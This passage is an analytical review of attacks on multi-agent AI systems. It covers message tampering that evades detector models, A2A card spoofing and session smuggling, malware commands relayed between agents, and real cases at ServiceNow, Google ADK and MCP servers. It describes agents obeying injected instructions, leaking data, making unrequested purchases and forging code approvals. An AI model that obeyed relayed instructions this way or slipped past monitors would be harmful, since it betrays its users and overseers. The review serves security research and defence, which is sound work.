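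The experiments with MAST used agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released in 2024. The agents worked in a chain, a hierarchy or a flat layout where all discussed the task as equals. The tasks were exam questions, programming problems, and longer coding and research assignments from a benchmark for multi-agent systems.

Four attacks served as baselines. Debate-Attack adds a malicious agent to the discussion, and AutoInject puts errors into messages. The other two were the targeted and refusal versions of AiTM, averaged over the three levels of persuasion. A separate Llama-3.1-70B, the detector, checked each message for malicious content and for whether it fitted its sender and the task. The stealth score reflects how well the attack got past this detector. The table shows the range of each result across all layouts and tasks, in per cent.

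| Attack | Success | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 71.8–95.3 | 67.5–82.6 |
| AiTM, targeted | 47.6–81.8 | 29.6–48.5 |
| AiTM, refusal | 62.2–84.6 | 12.1–31.9 |
| AutoInject | 16.6–36.5 | 61.7–76.9 |
| Debate-Attack | 22.6–62.6 | 40.3–69.8 |

The stealth score appears to be the share of the attacker's messages that passed the detector. If so, the detector caught between a sixth and a third of MAST's messages and most of AiTM's. Using GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector lowered MAST's stealth score only slightly. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the detector flagged harmless messages, so it is hard to say whether a company could have used it.

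The limits on similarity account for much of the stealth. When Yan and colleagues removed the limit on the main statement, stealth on the longer assignments fell from 78.6 to 53.6 per cent, while success hardly changed. In one physics question, MAST altered the quantitative reasoning in the first two rounds but not in the third. The agents carried the errors forward themselves and agreed on a wrong answer.

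The comparison of success rates is biased towards MAST, however. MAST chooses its own goal for each task, and an attack counts as successful if that goal appears in the final output. AiTM was given a fixed goal, which is harder to achieve. For example, introducing any error into a payment order is easier than inserting a particular account number. MAST was also trained on tasks from the same three benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used to test it.

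Stronger agents resisted somewhat better. Yan and colleagues call the difference marginal, but on exam questions in the chain, the attack success rate fell from 81.6 per cent with Llama agents to 63.7 per cent with GPT-4o. The hierarchy gave no reliable protection either. Targeted AiTM was less successful in the hierarchy than in the chain on all six task sets, but MAST was most successful in the hierarchy on five of the six.

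### Weighing messages by the model's attention

Using a language model to judge each message is slow, and MAST evaded most such checks. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses signals from inside a model as it processes the message. Pengfei He led both this work and the AiTM study. The paper's method, A-Trust, relies on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences a language model's next step. The model has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the text.

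A-Trust passes the message through Llama-3.1-8B, together with the task description, the conversation so far and a generic agent profile that is the same for every agent. For each head, it takes the weights *α*₁ to *α*ₙ that the last piece of text gives to the *n* pieces of the message and combines them into one number:

*a* = average over all layers of (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The model has 32 heads in each layer, so every message becomes a list of 32 numbers. Six simple statistical classifiers estimate from this list whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks the message if any score is above its threshold. He, Dai and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad example had only one of these faults. Bad messages tended to draw more attention than good ones, and different faults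 activated different heads.

In tests against the refusal version of AiTM in CAMEL, with agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, A-Trust flagged 79.5–87.1 per cent of the attacker's messages and cut the attack's success rate from 73.5–94.6 per cent to 14.1–24.8 per cent. A language model that scored the messages on the same six criteria as A-Trust caught at most 67.7 per cent and took almost 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust. The gain was similar when the agents ran on GPT-4o, without retraining the classifiers.

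These results provide little evidence about careful attackers, because a demand that everyone refuse the task is irrelevant to the task and so should be among the easier messages to flag. He, Dai and colleagues did not test MAST or the targeted version of AiTM. They came closest to testing subtle changes with AutoInject, which rewrites an agent's messages to add errors. On physics questions in the complete layout, AutoInject raised the share of wrong answers from 39.6 to 74.5 per cent, and A-Trust reduced it to 49.1 per cent.

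Factual accuracy is also A-Trust's weakest criterion. At the chosen threshold, its classifier for false statements wrongly flagged 33 per cent of the messages without factual errors. The system therefore has another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check uncertain claims with Google Search. A search engine can't confirm a supplier's account number, so the accounts office would have to connect the check to its own records. Comparing the number with those records would prevent the theft without any analysis of attention.

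A-Trust flagged between 6.7 and 9.6 per cent of messages in tasks that the system had solved correctly without an attack. This adds up over a long conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent and ten independent messages, the chance of blocking at least one harmless message is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

He, Dai and colleagues write that, without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent in every setting. Their results show larger losses in several settings, up to 4.1 percentage points on programming problems in the complete layout.

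They also tested a rule that removes an agent if the filter flags more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 tasks. The rule cut AiTM's success rate to 2.5 per cent or less, and it removed no agents when there was no attack. But AiTM doesn't compromise any agent, so the rule removes an honest agent whose channel the attacker controls. If the accounts office used this rule, an intruder at the gateway could get the invoice reader removed by making its reports look suspicious.

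No test included an attacker who knew about A-Trust. He, Dai and colleagues discuss an attacker who adjusts messages until they pass, but consider this unrealistic because it would require access to the trust scores inside the system. The attacker may not need that access, because A-Trust runs on a model that anyone can download, and the researchers have published their code and training data. An attacker could use these to build a copy and test messages on it.

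## Experiments in which the attacker speaks as a peer

To alter messages in transit, an attacker must be between two honest agents. It may be easier to register a new agent or mislead one already in the system. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report success rates of around 80 to 100 per cent for such attacks, but in many of their tests no one impersonates another agent.

### Six attacks on sample A2A systems

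In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested systems built from the A2A project's own sample programs, which they obtained in September 2025, six months before the release of version 1.0.0. A host agent, the orchestrator, passes parts of the user's request to three remote agents over A2A. All four agents run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers made travel, healthcare and finance versions of this system by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards.

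Their attacker understands A2A's rules, such as how a registry lists agents and which states a task passes through. The attack can come when the system admits an agent, when it divides the work, or when an agent fetches a file or returns a result. The researchers sort their six attacks into those that manipulate the supply chain, which affect the choice of agents, and those that exploit weaknesses in protocol logic, which a participant can carry out once the agents are chosen. The table gives the range across the three systems, in per cent, without a defence and with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial filter.

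| Attack | Attacker | What counts as success | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supply chain* | | | | |
| Agent card spoofing | Someone who adds altered copies of a card | The model doesn't pick the genuine card | 82–83 | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | A registered agent with abilities missing from its card | The system doesn't notice | 100 | Not tested |
| *Protocol logic* | | | | |
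| Cycle overflow | The user | Agents hand a task back and forth until time runs out | 100 | 66–73 |
| Half-open task flooding | The user | Unanswered questions tie up the service | 100 | 85–91 |
| Agent-side request forgery | The user | A remote agent opens an internal address and returns a planted marker | 100 | 23–48 |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | A remote agent | A result containing a test script reaches the client | 100 | 91–94 |

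Three of the six attacks come from a user, who needs no false identity. In one flooding example, the user asks for a cheap hotel but leaves out the dates, so the agent has to ask for them. An attacker who sends many such requests and never replies can fill the queue. The filter between the user and the system is unlikely to block an ordinary hotel search. Limiting how many tasks each caller can leave unanswered would work better. The remote agent could guard against request forgery by refusing to open internal addresses, and the host could guard against cycle overflow by stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

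The samples evidently lacked such limits. Developers of commercial products may add them, so a 100 per cent success rate on sample programs is weak evidence of how often the attacks would work elsewhere. The criterion for script injection is also lenient. The remote agent placed its test script in a block of code within a document, and the attack counted as successful once the document reached the client, whether or not a browser would have run the script.

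The attacks also work outside A2A. On the Agent Network Protocol, another protocol for connecting agents, spoofing succeeded in 98 per cent of cases and the other five attacks succeeded every time. Three of the attacks also succeeded every time in a system built with LangGraph, a framework without agent discovery.

### Choosing between near-identical cards

Card spoofing is the only one of the six that tests a false agent identity. A language model wrote a card for an invented agent, then made copies with one small change each, such as a letter from another alphabet or a higher version number. A second model had to choose one card for a task. The rate of 82 to 83 per cent is an average over five models, of which Grok 4 did best.

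These rates need to be compared with guessing. If *k* false cards stand beside one genuine card, a random choice is wrong with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). The main test used ten or eleven cards (the paper gives both numbers), so guessing would fail 90 or 91 per cent of the time. The models did slightly better than that. An appendix varies the number of false cards:

| False cards | Wrong choices, per cent | Expected from guessing, per cent |
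|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 75 |
| 5 | 87 | 83 |
| 7 | 95 | 88 |
| 10 | 99 | 91 |

Li, Chu and colleagues interpret the rise as a near-total collapse of the discovery process. Most of the rise would occur even if the model picked at random, because each extra false card lowers the chance of picking the genuine one. The appendix gives 99 per cent for ten false cards, compared with 82 to 83 per cent in the main test, perhaps because the main figure averages several models.

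Only one of the nine kinds of alteration the researchers describe changes the address to which the client sends its tasks, so a wrong choice would not always have helped an attacker. For example, a client that chose a copy with a different version number would still contact the genuine agent.

They also wrote stricter instructions that tell the model to reject any card without a valid signature and to answer "0" if no card qualifies. But the card template has no signature field, so a model that followed these instructions exactly would reject every card and answer "0". Under the study's definition, this cautious answer would count as a success for the attacker because the model would have failed to identify the genuine card.

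The test does show that a language model reading only the cards is a poor judge of which one is authentic. Some alterations can't be detected from the text alone, such as a change of version number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. A program with a stored hash of the approved card, or a list of trusted keys, could identify the authentic one without a model.

### The damage to normal work

The capability-cloaking test puts a dishonest agent in an otherwise normal system. The agent's card looks harmless, but its program makes up every answer and multiplies all numbers by a factor between 100 and 1,000. Its instructions also tell it to add a banner stating that the data is fabricated. The system never recognised the mismatch between the card and the agent's behaviour, so it was counted as fooled every time.

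The attack lowered the average score on ordinary tasks from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. A defence can also reduce useful work by blocking or delaying harmless requests. Li, Chu and colleagues could have measured this with the 300 ordinary tasks in their benchmark, but they don't report how the systems performed on ordinary tasks with the filter switched on. Without that result, a company can't judge whether reducing request forgery from 100 per cent to between 23 and 48 per cent justifies any loss of useful work.

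As with an exaggerated list of skills, a signature on the card would not help. The accounts office would need to check the results, for example by comparing a few invoices with the totals that the rented reader returns.

### The same command by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, looked more directly at whether models obey other agents too readily. They asked agents to run a command that installs malware and gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The command reached the agent in one of three ways:

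- Directly, as part of the request to the agent.
- In a retrieved document, where hidden text carried the command while the user asked an ordinary question.
- From a peer that called on the agent to carry out the command.

In an earlier version of the paper, the peer is an agent that answers questions about documents and has read the hostile text. It calls a second agent, which can use the computer's command line. The calling agent is genuine, so the attack is a relayed injection.

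The current version covers 18 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers combined two persuasive messages with three forms of the command, which gave six prompts for each model and route. They counted a model as vulnerable if at least one prompt worked. The last column below gives the share of all 108 model-prompt combinations that worked, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

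| Route | Vulnerable models, earlier version (17 models) | Vulnerable models, current version (18 models) | Successful prompts, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Peer | 82.4% | 100% | about 82% |

The earlier version presented its results as a clear order of danger, with direct requests least effective, documents in the middle and peers at the top. In the current version, direct requests work on more models than documents do. The set of models changed slightly between versions, and the current one reports the search over six prompts. (The earlier text also contains a stray set of rates, 46.2, 69.2 and 84.6 per cent, which would fit counts out of 13 models and probably comes from an even earlier draft.)

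Counting a model as vulnerable after one success pushes the rates up. If each of six prompts had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, at least one would work with probability

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

100 per cent of models can be "vulnerable" even when many individual attempts fail. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, obeyed one of six direct prompts and one of six documents, but four of six requests that came through a peer.

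That difference is evidence that the route has some effect. Claude 4 Opus obeyed two prompts when they were sent directly and five when they came through a peer, and Llama 4 went from none to four. The peer route was clearly more dangerous for models that usually refused direct requests. Models that obeyed nearly every direct prompt had little room to get worse, and a few obeyed slightly less often when the prompt came through a peer.

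The difference between sending a message directly and sending it through a peer varied with the message's wording. A message that demanded immediate action, in disguised spelling, succeeded about 61 per cent of the time when sent directly and about 91 per cent when sent through a peer. For a message that told the model to ignore what it knew and not to answer until it had run the command, the success rate fell from about 87 per cent (47 of 54 attempts) when sent directly to about 74 per cent (40 of 54) through a peer.

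Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different rules to agents than to people, but more than the sender changed between their tests. In their example of the peer route, the second agent receives only the command, without the shouting and demands that might have revealed the attack. Its standing instructions also tell it that other agents will call on it to complete operations, whereas the directly attacked agent is told only that user requests may contain commands. The second agent may therefore obey a command because its instructions describe that as its job, regardless of who sends it.

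A further test, with three models, gave the agent only one tool, which checked whether another computer was reachable. The direct and document routes still worked, because the tool passed the model's text to the command line without checking it. The peer route failed because the second agent extracted the address it needed and dropped the rest. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file search that could also run commands, all three models carried out the attack by the peer route too. Which routes are most dangerous therefore depends on the tool as well as the sender. A reachability tool that accepted only valid addresses would have blocked the first attack by every route.

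### A claim of authority in the user's request

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose name stands for Threats and Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems, reports results for an attack it calls impersonation. The attacker adds a sentence to the user's request saying that an administrator or another person in authority has asked for the action. The attack doesn't involve an agent using a false name or forged messages between agents. In the accounts office, this would be a trainee telling the orchestrator that the finance director has approved a payment.

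Their four-agent systems cover education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each of the six attacks has ten test cases per field. The harmful actions are simulated tools, and an impersonation attack succeeds if an agent calls the targeted tool. The table averages the published success rates (in per cent) over ten models for three ways of organising the agents in AutoGen. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, Round Robin gives each agent a turn in a fixed order, and in Swarm each agent chooses the next.

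| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority in the user's request | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Direct prompt injection | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| One compromised agent that returns false or useless results | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Agents that contradict each other | 10 | 23 | 14 |

Attacks placed in the user's request work best, and attacks by genuine members of the system that turn hostile work less well. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a compromised agent that tried to persuade its peers. The attack failed with every model, in every field and arrangement, and they suggest that current agents resist persuasion when it is used alone.

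This seems to contradict the malware study, in which the peer route worked on all 18 models, but the tasks were different. In that study, a second agent received a direct command, and its job was to carry it out. In TAMAS, a hostile agent had to persuade other agents, which had their own jobs, to do something harmful. Agent-in-the-Middle also relies on persuasion, so its success is harder to reconcile with this failure. Its attacker could rewrite everything the victim received and adapt to each reply, which may be a large advantage over being one of several agents in a conversation.

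The researchers attribute the success of false authority claims to the priority agents give to people in authority, but they don't separate this effect from obedience to the request itself. Direct prompt injection, which tells the agents to ignore their earlier instructions, did slightly better than false authority claims under Magentic-One and clearly worse in Swarm. The two attacks use different requests, so comparing them can't show how much the claim of authority contributed.

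A low attack rate can also mean that a system isn't good at anything. In Round Robin, authority claims succeeded in only 40 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the lowest figure for any of the ten models. But the same system made only 17 per cent of the tool calls that harmless tasks required. Kavathekar and colleagues take this into account with a combined score, the harmonic mean of a safety score *S* and the performance on harmless tasks *P*:

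score = 2*SP* / (*S* + *P*)

With *S* = 54 and *P* = 17, the combined score is about 26 out of 100. In the same arrangement, GPT-4o had a much lower safety score of 25 but a higher combined score of 33, because it completed far more of the harmless work.

### Three rates of 82 per cent

By coincidence, a success rate of about 82 per cent appears in all three studies.

| What the attacker does | Does anyone assume an agent's identity? | What counts as success | What the 82 per cent counts |
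|---|---|---|---|
| Adds altered copies of an agent card | Yes, though most copies keep the genuine address | The model doesn't choose the original | Choices between cards |
| Gets a genuine agent to pass on a command | No | The malware runs | Models on which the attack worked (earlier version) |
| Adds a claim of authority to the user's request | No; he claims a person's backing | An agent calls a simulated harmful tool | Test cases, averaged over ten models |

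Averaging these rates or ranking the attacks by them would be meaningless. A model can choose the wrong card without doing harm, while a single success in the malware study gives the attacker control of a computer. The requests also differ in how obviously harmful they are, which affects how often a model refuses.

Even within one study, the success rate of an attack can depend heavily on how success is defined. Kavathekar and colleagues count an attack by colluding agents as successful only if both hostile agents call their harmful tools. With GPT-4o in Round Robin, this happened in 6 per cent of cases, but at least one of the two agents called its tool in 48 per cent. If one call were enough to delete a company's records, the second figure would be the relevant one.

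The word "impersonation" is similarly confusing. Li, Chu and colleagues use it for both card spoofing and capability cloaking, although a cloaked agent keeps its own name and lies only about what it does. In TAMAS, it means a false statement about who wants something done. A list of approved keys would stop a copied card that pointed to another server, but not the trainee, who has logged in under his own name. The payment agent could still refuse him because he has no right to approve payments.

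### What a control would have to hold constant

A high success rate for a message that appears to come from a peer has at least three possible explanations. The model may trust other agents more than it trusts people. It may refuse too little in general, and would have followed the same instruction from anyone. Or the surrounding program may fail to check who sent the message, which lets an attacker use a name that the model has good reason to trust.

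An experiment could separate weak refusal from the effect of naming a peer by changing only the stated sender. Researchers would attribute one harmful request to the user, a known peer, an unknown agent or nobody, keeping its wording, its place in the context, and the agent's standing instructions and tools the same. If the model obeyed 80 per cent of the time in every case, the problem would be weak refusal. If it obeyed the user 20 per cent of the time and the peer 80 per cent, the 60-point difference would measure the effect of naming a peer. Researchers should test harmless requests the same way, because the model might comply more often with any request from an agent.

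To test the third explanation, the researchers would need to send a forged message and, for comparison, a relayed injection to two versions of the system, one of which verifies the sender before the model sees the text. The check should stop the forged message but let the relayed injection through.

None of the three studies ran this set of controls. Lupinacci and colleagues came closest, and their results point to both trust in peers and weak refusal. The increases for Claude 4 and Llama 4 suggest that how a command reaches the model matters. But about three quarters of the direct prompts (80) also worked, and in 11 of those cases the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. A missing identity check can't explain the peer results, because the calling agent was genuine.

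The authority claims in TAMAS would need a simpler control that makes the same requests without the claim. Kavathekar and colleagues write that well-aligned agents would reject these actions under normal conditions, but none of their six attacks tests this. In the card-spoofing test, the model had no record of the original card, so the missing identity check accounts for most of the result by design.

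The answer affects what a company should fix first. If the payment agent trusts the orchestrator's name too much, its developer can train it to question unusual orders from peers. If it would send money to anyone who asked, a better sender label won't help, and the company has to limit the agent's tools and the accounts it can pay. Those limits work in both cases, so the company can set them before the experiment is done.

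The newest models in the three studies, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, date from 2025. Refusal rates may have changed in either direction since then, especially where developers have trained models on such attacks.

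## Demonstrations on real products and recorded incidents

The experiments described so far ran on benchmarks and sample programs. From October 2025, security researchers also reported attacks on agents connected by A2A, on commercial software and on one of Google's public code repositories. Most of these reports describe an attack that worked but give no success rate. They are more useful for identifying which check was missing and whether the vendor thought it was needed.

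### Session smuggling over A2A

Unit 42 (2025), the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, named agent session smuggling in October 2025 and built two demonstrations of it. In both, a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio passes a question about market news to an attacker-controlled research assistant on another server.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before it finished the task, as A2A allows. The financial assistant answered with its standing instructions, the details of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log shows 17 entries from this exchange between the request for news and the reply. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news.

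In the second demonstration, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker had to know beforehand which tools the financial assistant had, but could have learned this from the first attack.

Session smuggling doesn't quite fit any of the four cases. The research assistant uses its own name, nobody alters its messages, and nobody has misled it. The effect on the financial assistant is much like that of a relayed injection, because every identity check passes. The system lacked an authorisation check. The user had asked for news, which doesn't require a tool that buys shares. If the surrounding program had blocked that tool during the task, the purchase would have failed even if the model had attempted it.

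Unit 42 recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the interface or a notification on the user's phone. This would have stopped the purchase, but probably not the leak, since few developers would think to ask for confirmation before one agent answers another's question.

Another recommendation is to compare the remote agent's messages with the user's original request and end the session if they drift too far from it. But this check might miss a question about someone's shareholdings, which is close to a request for investment news. A patient attacker could probably stay within the limit by making small changes, as MAST did.

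Unit 42 also recommends signed agent cards. It claims they eliminate impersonation but acknowledges that they don't prevent an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. The impersonation claim holds only for clients that keep a list of trusted keys.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in A2A itself, so there was nothing for a vendor to patch. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It considers MCP servers less suited to the attack because they generally keep no record of earlier calls and typically don't run a model. An MCP server that kept a record and ran a model could presumably carry on the same kind of conversation.

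### Now Assist and the recruited agent

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other company records. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find one another and share work. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a business-software security company, showed that text from an outsider could reach a more powerful agent through this feature. The security news site The Hacker News (2025) covered his findings that November.

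Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack went as follows:

1. The user opened a ticket and put instructions for an agent in its description.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket.
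3. The first agent followed the instructions and, lacking the tools for them, got the second agent to help.
4. The second agent read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could see them.

In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

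This was a relayed injection between genuine agents. It is a confused deputy problem, because the system correctly identified the person giving the order but did not account for who wrote the instructions. By default, Now Assist agents act with the rights of the person who started the conversation, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. The administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets, so checking her rights would not have stopped the copying. Limiting the agents to what the task required would have stopped it, because an agent doesn't need to copy a second ticket to categorise the first.

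Three default settings made the attack possible. The available language models supported agent discovery, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it.

Costello recommends giving each task its own team of agents and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. He notes that the attack works only if the tools can run without approval. But one system setting, off by default, lets all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them already can.

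ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it was expected under the default settings, but told The Hacker News that this made it alarming. The agents did collaborate as designed, but the defaults connected an agent that reads strangers' text to one that can change records, and customers had to notice this themselves.

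### An email address as proof of identity

Costello reported a different flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. It became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni calls it BodySnatcher. ServiceNow's software accepted the attacker as someone else, so this attack needed no hostile document.

ServiceNow lets outside chat programs, such as a company's Slack bot, pass messages to its own assistant. The outside program logs in with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person chatting to an account. When ServiceNow opened this route to outside AI agents, it used the same secret for every customer and never changed it. Anyone with the secret could impersonate any user by giving that user's email address, without a password or a second login step.

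On its own, this flaw had limited effects. ServiceNow sent replies to an address that the attacker didn't control, so he could send messages as an administrator but not read the answers. Costello found that, at worst, the attacker could send a human support worker a message that appeared to come from a trusted colleague.

ServiceNow's agents made the flaw far more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that would run any active agent the caller had permission to use, even one never deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow also gave customers an example agent that could create records in any table, and its identifier was the same for every customer.

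Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full administrator rights. He then reset the account's password and logged in. In an ordinary attack of this kind, the attacker would have needed the new account's identifier from the reply to assign the role. Costello asked the agent to create the account and assign the role in one request, so the agent filled in the identifier and he never had to see it.

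The attack combines impersonation with forgery. ServiceNow accepted the attacker's program as an approved outside agent, then treated its orders as coming from the administrator. Both were authentication failures that a separate secret for each customer and a proper user login would have prevented. ServiceNow's A2A interface required an account, but the attacker avoided that requirement by using the older chat route, which led to the same agents.

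GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the second half of the attack. The attacker gained access with a false identity, but could create an administrator account only because an example agent had far more privileges than it needed.

According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, a week after the report, and gave patches to partners and self-hosting customers. It also removed the example agent. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far, but it offers no comparison to support the ranking and sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents.

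### A bot with a collaborator's account

Google publishes its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents, on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). Google's team used one AI agent to comment on and label incoming pull requests. A more powerful agent ran only when someone with a trusted role in the repository called it by name in a comment.

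*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes a way around this restriction. The public agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account that Google had given the trusted role of collaborator. The restriction was based on the account's role, so the public agent's comments passed. An outsider could start the powerful agent by writing a pull request that got the public agent to post the right comment.

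Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the repository. The model ignored his first attempts, but complied once he presented the comment as a step required by the project's rules for contributors. The powerful agent then started and carried out his instructions. Its settings didn't restrict its built-in tools, so it could run commands on the machine and read an access token stored there.

The token didn't allow changes to the code, but it did allow its holder to edit other people's comments and post reviews as the repository's bot. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use this:

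1. The attacker makes some genuine contributions to gain the team's trust, then proposes a change with malicious code hidden in it.
2. A team member comments on the change and asks a colleague to review it.
3. The attacker uses a second pull request to take over the powerful agent.
4. The agent rewrites the team member's comment so that it appears to ask for an automatic review. It then posts an approval as the bot and cancels the request for a human review.

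The colleague who merges changes would find a complete record of a review that never happened. The attack starts with a relayed injection, then tampers with a genuine comment and forges an approval. The original mistake was to use authentication in place of authorisation. GitHub correctly identified the account behind the comment, but the account's role did not show that a trusted person had asked for anything. Google could have given the bot its own identity and excluded it from the list of accounts allowed to start the powerful agent.

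Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One analysed issues, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted user asked for them. The issue-analysing agent again posted as a collaborator, so it too could start the fix-writing agent. The fix-writing agent was supposed to run only two approved programs, but these could launch others, and nothing checked the files it wrote.

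According to Lisichkin, anyone who opened an issue could therefore run commands on the machine and steal three credentials, including the bot account's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud service account. He couldn't tell from outside how much access the credentials gave. Google later confirmed that the service-account key gave access to Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project used only for managing GitHub.

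Google accepted both reports. It declined to pay a reward for the first because an attacker would still have had to trick someone into merging the malicious code, but it credited Lisichkin and tightened the repository's security. The agents in the second report were gone by 2 July 2026, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. It rated the impact lower than Lisichkin had because code also passes through an internal review before it reaches Google's own codebase. That review is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could have poisoned the ADK itself, but it would not have protected the credentials.

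Pillar Security calls the case the first practical example of one agent being used to attack another in a real production environment. The vulnerable settings were in a real repository, but Lisichkin tested the first attack only in his replica. Costello had shown one agent recruiting another in a commercial product nine months earlier.

### Protocol pivoting

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, argues that attackers can exploit the transition between MCP and A2A in systems that use both. He calls this "protocol pivoting" and describes it in an IETF draft from June 2026, which gives his surname as Syed. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, divides the attack into four steps:

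1. Hostile instructions reach an agent that uses MCP.
2. The agent follows them and uses an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. It delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

In October 2026, news outlets reported that several organisations had fixed flaws he had found. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on a French site for developers, names Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French state's digital directorate (DINUM) and the US federal government. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five, omitting Rapid7 and the US government and adding an Indonesian city.

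The two accounts also differ on what Mohiuddin demonstrated. According to the French article, an attacker could get one agent to pass malicious instructions to others in every case. Stanciuc describes the common flaw more narrowly, as server-side request forgery (SSRF) in the organisations' MCP servers.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly, such as a service inside a company's network. The server itself sends the request, so despite the name, this isn't a forged message between agents. Syed warns in the draft that some cloud servers can reach an internal address that hands out login credentials. Blocking that address by name isn't enough, because an attacker can supply a permitted address that redirects to it.

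The French article gives severity scores for two of the flaws. Rapid7's (CVE-2026-97228) scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. Google's scored 8 and was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. An attacker who supplied part of an address could make the program follow a redirect into the internal network, because it didn't check where the redirect led. Google added lists of permitted and forbidden addresses, and the program now refuses to start with an unsafe base address. Mohiuddin praised the fix and noted that most MCP servers had nothing comparable.

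Google's flaw involves one program that follows a redirect, and an attacker could exploit it without a second agent or A2A, so its score of 8 doesn't measure the danger of protocol pivoting. The flaw could serve as the second step of Mohiuddin's attack, but it isn't evidence that the third and fourth steps work. His draft describes tests of a scanner for SSRF and similar flaws, run on programs deliberately built with those flaws, and leaves tests on production systems for later. It doesn't report a test of all four steps.

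Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, disagrees that protocol pivoting is a separate class of attack. He considers it essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026).

Vervier's description is right about how the attack starts, because none of the later steps happen if the first agent ignores the hostile instructions. His view also fits the NIST classification, which treats self-propagating injections as prompt injection. Separately naming every route an injected instruction can take would create many categories, most with the same remedies.

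Mohiuddin's description better explains how the damage spreads. An MCP server and an A2A agent can each check their callers correctly without either receiving any sign that the task began with a stranger's document. Eon's engineers found that the second agent may receive only the identity of the agent that called it. To fix this, a developer has to pass the user's identity and the limits of the task from one protocol to the other, and training a model to resist injection does not supply that information.

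But the same loss can occur between two agents that both use A2A, if the second has more authority than the first. Changing protocols only makes it more likely. Protocol pivoting is therefore best understood as a relayed injection across a boundary where developers often forget to pass on the limits. The weakness is familiar, but the name helps developers know where to look for it.

Neither description alone fits Google's flaw. Anyone who could supply the address could exploit it, with or without a language model. The French article quotes a similar analysis, which calls SSRF and injection old problems whose fixes haven't changed in 20 years, but credits Mohiuddin with coining a name that may get defenders and standards bodies to act.

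### Known abuse and the limits of case reports

All five cases come from researchers, and there is little evidence that criminals have used the same attacks.

| Case | Where the researchers ran the attack | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Session smuggling | On two agents that they had set up | Unit 42 had observed none |
| Now Assist | On a ServiceNow system with a test user | None reported |
| ServiceNow impersonation | On a ServiceNow system | No evidence of any, according to The Hacker News; GCVE lists exploitation as "none" |
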